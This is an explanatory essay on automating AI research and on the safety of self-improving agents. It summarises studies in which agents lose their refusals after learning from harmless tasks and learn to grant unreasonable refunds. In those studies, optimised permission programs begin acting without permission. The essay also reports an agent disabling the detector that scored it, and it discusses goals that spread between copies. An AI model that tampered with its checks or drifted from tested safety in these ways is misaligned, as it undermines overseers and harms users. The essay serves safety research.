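Laboratories also report how much research their models do with little help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages in which models took on larger and larger pieces of work. Until 2023, people wrote the code themselves. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited entire files.

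In September 2026, the company announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. In this work, according to ABC News, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise it.

That share is too small to explain a doubling by itself. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the work overall would go $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times as fast. Unless Claude is mostly doing extra work that people would never have had time for, the rest of the speed-up must come from its help with tasks that people lead. Employees likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them.

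This kind of help is limited by the parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose AI made three-quarters of the work instantaneous but didn't affect the last quarter, which might include deciding which results to trust. Research would go four times as fast, and no further improvement in the first three-quarters could make it any faster. In the earlier model, $l$ would fall towards 1, and $r$ would soon fall below 1 as problems got harder. To avoid that, models would have to take over the last quarter too.

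CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important stages of training. But METR sees signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

OpenAI describes a similar position. In September it announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028. The gap between the two may be larger than the names suggest, because a researcher also has to decide which tasks are worth doing, and a system that excels at assigned work may have had no practice at that. OpenAI also wrote that it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

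Some forecasters expect the change sooner. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the earlier ones. Companies probably automated the easiest tasks first, so the trend could slow. But it could also hold, because better models will be doing the harder tasks.

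### Why one speed-up is not enough

Suppose a laboratory's models gained 10 points one year and 19 the next. There are at least two possible explanations. A new tool may have raised the pace once, after which it stays the same, or each year's gains may be speeding up the next year's.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pace rises once | 10 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| The pace rises every year | 10 | 19 | 36 | 69 |

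METR's estimate compares the equivalent of the first two columns, where the rows are identical. Even if the pace rose only once and stayed there, Anthropic would make ten years' worth of its old progress in a little over five.

Progress in AI has jumped before without obviously compounding. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability, including one that keeps getting steeper, and tested how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines described those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Reasoning models brought a jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. This pattern fits a single important invention better than a process in which each improvement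 speeds up the next.

The analysis predates most of the models behind METR's estimate, three of which were unreleased and finished training between July and October. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that ability jumped with Mythos and that progress was equally fast before and after. He thinks the internal models rule this out. If he is right, the case for a lasting change of pace depends heavily on a few models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

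Successive estimates of the speed-up have risen too. Anthropic estimated it at 1.5 or more in its document on Opus 5.5 and at 1.7 in its document on Haiku 5.5, and METR later estimated it at 1.9. Compounding would produce a rising series, but so could adding new models to a calculation of a single change of pace. METR says its figure is higher than the Haiku one because it includes newer models. The 1.7 figure is also well within METR's margin of error.

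METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen again, which would be better evidence of compounding. But it offers them as a reason its estimate might be too low, and doesn't claim to have shown a second acceleration.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or research compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it concluded that there is a significant risk of still faster acceleration. This is the closest the study comes to estimating $r$. METR isn't confident in the conclusion, because its understanding of the limits changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

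Better measurements would help, but they are becoming harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this difficulty in METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test can't measure how much the next model improves, and $r$ is a comparison of those gains.

### What would show compounding in an agent?

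It is easier to test an agent than a company, because a researcher can run the same agent again with one part changed. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* compares studies by whether they include four kinds of check, each of which excludes a simpler explanation:

- **Independent testing** uses tasks that played no part in choosing the changes, so that lucky versions don't look like better ones.
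- **Resource controls** give the systems equal computing power. Otherwise, a later version may do better only because it made more attempts.
- **Transfer probes** give the improved system a different kind of task. An agent that has learned how to improve should do so faster there too.
- **Multi-round evaluation** follows the system long enough to see whether the gains grow or shrink.

The most important comparison in The Darwin Gödel Machine did not use equal budgets. Hyperagents did better on transfer, because its experienced meta agents had a head start on a new task. But their gains levelled off over a longer run, so $r$ fell below 1.

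The survey concludes that existing studies don't establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates. It identifies poor feedback as a central obstacle, along with the difficulty of confirming gains independently and interference between updates. Larger models don't automatically prevent this interference, because an agent that makes more changes creates more opportunities for them to conflict.

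A laboratory could run a version of the Hyperagents comparison on its own researchers. It would give one group the newest model and a similar group last year's model, with equal computing power, and see which group produced the better training method after three months. Repeating this with each new generation would show whether the newer model's advantage was growing. But some researchers would have to work for months with an inferior model, which a company racing its competitors would be reluctant to allow.

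## What can go wrong when a deployed system changes itself?

An agent that changes itself can lose safe habits it had when its developer tested it. In several experiments, agents that had practised only on harmless tasks then carried out more harmful requests than before. A developer can catch many of these losses by testing every new version. Even then, a faulty version can stay in use if the system has no good rule for replacing it.

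### Testing something that keeps changing

Before release, developers give a model thousands of requests, including dangerous ones, and examine how it responds. The results apply only as long as the model stays the same. In the notation used earlier, the developer tests $A_0$, but a customer some months later is using $A_t$. If 10,000 customers have agents that keep their own notes, these soon become 10,000 different agents, and the developer has tested none of them in their current form.

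Some changes are easier to check than others. Anyone can read a note, and a programmer can read a change to the agent's code, though a long one takes hours. Nobody can read a weight update this way, so the developer has to test the model's behaviour again.

Any fault is more serious when copies of an agent share notes or skills. If 40 copies load the same notes file, one false line affects all 40. Deleting the line may not undo the damage, because the copies may have written new notes or skills based on it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that unsafe effects can outlast the original experience in this way. It cites a benchmark that tests for cases where an agent acts without permission because it falsely remembers receiving it.

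### Safety lost through ordinary practice

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after self-improvement. The paper uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong without anyone intending it, unlike the deliberate poisoning by users discussed earlier.

Two of their experiments tested agents with 160 requests to write malicious software. In one, a coding agent first spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and saving strategies from its attempts. In the other, an automatic search spent 20 rounds using ordinary programming exercises to improve an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows.

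| What changed | Refused, before | Refused, after | Wrote the malicious code, before | Wrote it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved strategies (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. But the combining step favoured detailed solutions, so it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. Selecting the best of several attempts, which helps agents with ordinary tasks, also made this one better at harmful tasks.

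Changes to the weights had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, which practise on Python puzzles that they set themselves. All of them gave fewer safe answers after training, although the puzzles contained nothing harmful. The researchers then repeated the training and tested two models every 10 steps, and found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, since the models didn't practise refusing while they solved puzzles. But some of the starting models had only learned to predict text, so they had less of a habit of refusing to begin with than a commercial model would.

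An agent that operates a computer also became less careful after self-training. It completed 55.3% of unsafe tasks, up from 39.5%, according to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026). It began clicking on phishing websites, which it had avoided before.

Some losses were sudden. Shao's team simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it 10 test requests after every 10 rounds. It behaved steadily until round 50. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. Ten requests are too few to measure the drop precisely, but what the agent had learned is clear from the logs. A shop that tested its agent monthly could miss such a change for weeks and keep paying unreasonable refunds.

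In a larger version of this experiment, leading models chose the action with the best past ratings in more than 60% of 40 cases, even though it harmed the user or the business. They never did so without memories. But the researchers had written those memories, so the result shows that agents follow misleading experience, not how often they would collect it.

The study also tested tools that agents write and later reuse. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of these tests ended unsafely. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack archives, then use it on one designed to overwrite system files. This figure is weaker evidence about self-improvement than the before-and-after comparisons, because models often write insecure code even when they are not improving themselves.

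### Do other teams find the same?

The closest thing to a replication is *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), though they used different agents and tests and describe the earlier study as concurrent with theirs. They gave seven models lessons saved from harmless tasks, then asked them to do harmful things in a web browser or a simulated household. All seven carried out more of the harmful requests than before.

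The lessons came from ReasoningBank, the memory system described earlier. A longer prompt alone can make a model less reliable, so the researchers also replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser requests that each agent carried out.

| Model | No lessons | Lessons from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
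| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length accounts for little of the change. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rest to the lessons' content, which is nearly always about how to get something done and rarely about when to stop. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more lessons at once.

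Members of the same team had found that irrelevant lessons raised success rates almost as much as ReasoningBank's own. The two results are compatible if almost any advice about completing tasks pushes an agent to act. If so, a person could read every note in the file, find nothing wrong, and still have a less safe agent.

Some of the increase reflects greater competence rather than weaker caution, though the outcome is equally bad for the user. In up to 17% of the newly unsafe cases in the browser and up to 39% in the household, the agent had previously failed at the harmful task only because it put its answer in the wrong format, and the lessons fixed that.

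Saving examples of refusals kept the agents safer, but they also refused harmless requests and completed fewer ordinary tasks. It is therefore hard to balance a large memory just by adding the kind of example it lacks.

*SEABench* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Agents that had improved themselves had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for agents that had not. The self-improved agents also completed more ordinary tasks in all but one of the combinations tested. The benchmark searches for situations that lead to failure, so neither figure is an estimate of how often agents fail in normal use.

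### Why a known fault can stay in use

Once a fault is found, it still has to be removed. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens next, using small programs that decide whether an agent may take a protected action.

The original program in each experiment is correct but slow, because it calls a permission service before every action. A language model edits the program to make it faster. One natural edit, which passes every test, caches the service's response and calls the service again only when the user's access token gets a new version number.

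The service then changes its rules to let one person lend access to another, so an assistant should lose access when the manager who lent it loses theirs. But when that happens, the assistant's token keeps the same version number, so the edited program keeps acting without permission. The original program still works because it checks permission every time.

After such a change, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to block permitted actions instead, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The situation that broke the programs did not exist when they were tested, so missing it was not careless.

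The researchers then followed 48 runs of systems that keep an archive of programs and choose among them by score. The runs used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called OpenEvolve. In 22 runs, the system kept using an unsafe program although its archive held a correct one. It was still relying on scores from before the rules changed, which ranked the unsafe program highest.

Retesting the stored programs and updating their scores solved most of the problem. The table shows the 48 runs after 60 edits. A "fully correct" program takes no forbidden action and completes all the permitted ones.

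| Scores used | Unsafe, updated tests | Fully correct, updated tests | Unsafe, new combinations of events | Fully correct, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Updated | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

The last two columns come from tests that were not used to choose the programs. These tests showed that five programs that had passed the updated tests were still wrong.

It matters which program the system retests. In a related experiment with 72 runs, 22 unsafe programs stayed in use when the system retested only the program it would edit next, but none did when it retested the program it was about to run.

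A fault can also persist when the rules stay the same and the tests work. If the current program fails and the editor's two proposed replacements fail too, many systems keep the faulty current program. In trials starting from 42 faulty programs, both replacements failed six times with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor and eight times with Sonnet. Keeping the current program left all of these cases unsafe, while returning to the original program made them all safe.

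### Repairing from the original

An editor can try to repair the faulty program or start again from the original. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same 42 faulty programs. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the editor tried to repair the faulty version, compared with one when it started again from the original. An editor working from the faulty version probably tends to keep the assumption that caused the fault.

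The difference nearly disappeared with stronger editors. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs either way, and Sonnet missed one when it started from the faulty version. But a system can cause harm before it reaches a good final result. In another experiment, Sonnet began with 24 correct programs and a limited set of tests that expanded after a few rounds. Fourteen runs used an unsafe program at some point, although only one run ended with an unsafe program.

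These experiments are more controlled than real deployments. Each run had a correct original version to return to, and the researchers knew exactly what counted as a violation. A deployed model that has spent a year learning a job may have no earlier version that is both safe and still useful.

### Could an agent's goals change?

The experiments measure what agents do and provide little evidence about whether their goals change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 sequence of essays on LessWrong, argues that these goals could change. It reports no experiments, but describes three ways this might happen.

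The simplest problem is unselected training data. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add ones that reward honesty, but after release the agent learns from whatever work it gets. The essay compares this to people whose jobs change them, such as salespeople who become more manipulative. Composer asked unnecessary questions to avoid a penalty, which is a mild example of how a real job can reward the wrong thing.

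An agent might also *revise its goals by thinking about them*. Suppose its developer trained it to be helpful and honest, and it meets a case where it can't be both. It might decide that helpfulness comes first and save that conclusion as a general rule. An agent that keeps learning could then apply the rule to every later case. The essay calls this "value systematization", which means replacing many separate values with a simpler and broader one.

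This is the most speculative of the three. An agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The essay says that several other researchers disagree with its view of what would cause such a change. It also says that some revisions will probably be improvements, as when people extend their moral concern to animals.

Third, *ideas can spread between copies*. Copies that share a memory can pass on a goal as easily as a fact. Alex Mallen, whom the essay cites, argues that a goal of gaining long-term influence would spread especially well, because an agent with that goal has a reason to pass it on. The refund example shows how a bad rule can enter one agent's memory, but nobody in these studies observed an agent deliberately spreading a goal.

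These three problems could combine if an agent picked up a bad habit at work, turned it into a principle, and saved it where other copies would read it. A commenter on the essay adds that an agent might tamper with its own reward. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments did disable the detector that scored it.

The essay also argues that developers would lose the advantage of doing safety training and tests last, because the agent would keep learning afterward. An agent with months of memories is harder to test, because the artificial memories used in tests may not resemble its real experiences. The agent could also learn dangerous information that the developer had left out of its training data.

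All these risks depend on how far the agent can drift from the tested version and whether people can read the changes. According to the essay, limited changes in text are therefore preferable to unlimited changes in the weights, although text is easier for an agent to copy elsewhere.

The essay lists four possible benefits as well:

- **Readable memories.** A monitor could examine what an agent knows, as well as what it is doing at the moment.
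- **Faster correction.** A developer could retrain an agent soon after it misbehaves, instead of waiting for the next model.
- **Better explanations.** An agent that remembers its past actions could explain them more accurately, if it is honest.
- **Help with safety research.** The essay names this benefit but doesn't develop it.

The results with harmless lessons weaken the case for the first benefit, because reading the notes will not reveal a danger that comes from their combined effect. The essay itself says the second benefit is uncertain, because a method that teaches agents new skills may not work as well for teaching them better behaviour.

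### What the safeguards cost

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction. Shao's team told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A short round of safety training on one of the Absolute Zero models raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below its original level.

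Filtering what an agent saves may work better. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes agents that complete a task unsafely and save the method as a skill. Its safeguard checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it reuses them. This reportedly stops unsafe skills from spreading while keeping most of the benefit of saving skills.

**Testing every version** is more reliable, but it reduces the gain. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, an editor with limited early testing cut running costs by 60.9%, but only 193 of 288 final programs were fully correct. With full testing from the start, all 288 were correct and the saving was 43.4%. These savings exclude the cost of testing. When each version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the edits saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost with testing was 63% of the original program's. A system that changes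 more often runs fewer batches per version, so testing uses up more of the savings.

Detecting rare failures requires large tests. An agent that does something dangerous once in 1,000 requests has about a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-request test without a failure, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. That risk may be acceptable for one release. But if a system produces 20 versions with this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A model that updates every five hours, as Composer can, would produce 20 versions in about four days.

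**Reverting to an earlier version** is quick if the developer has saved one, but the agent loses whatever else it has learned since. The saved version also needs to be tested again, because the rules may have changed. In Zhang's study, 20 of the 72 programs that had most recently passed the old tests were unsafe once the rules changed. If no saved version passes, the safe choice is to stop the agent until it is repaired. In 24 runs where a new rule made every stored program invalid, 23 had a working program after one round of edits and the other had one after two. Reverting restores only the agent, so the shop would still have to recover any wrongly paid refunds.

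**Human approval** slows learning the most. The shop's analyst can approve a one-line note in seconds. Approval adds less protection for a weight update, because a reviewer has little to examine except the test results. If approving an update took one working day, a model that could update almost five times a day would update once. Shao and colleagues recommend mandatory human review when an agent tries to change its basic goals or safety rules, and human approval before high-stakes actions. The agent could then save a note about `net_amt` by itself, but a person would have to approve a note that instructed it to grant refunds without asking.
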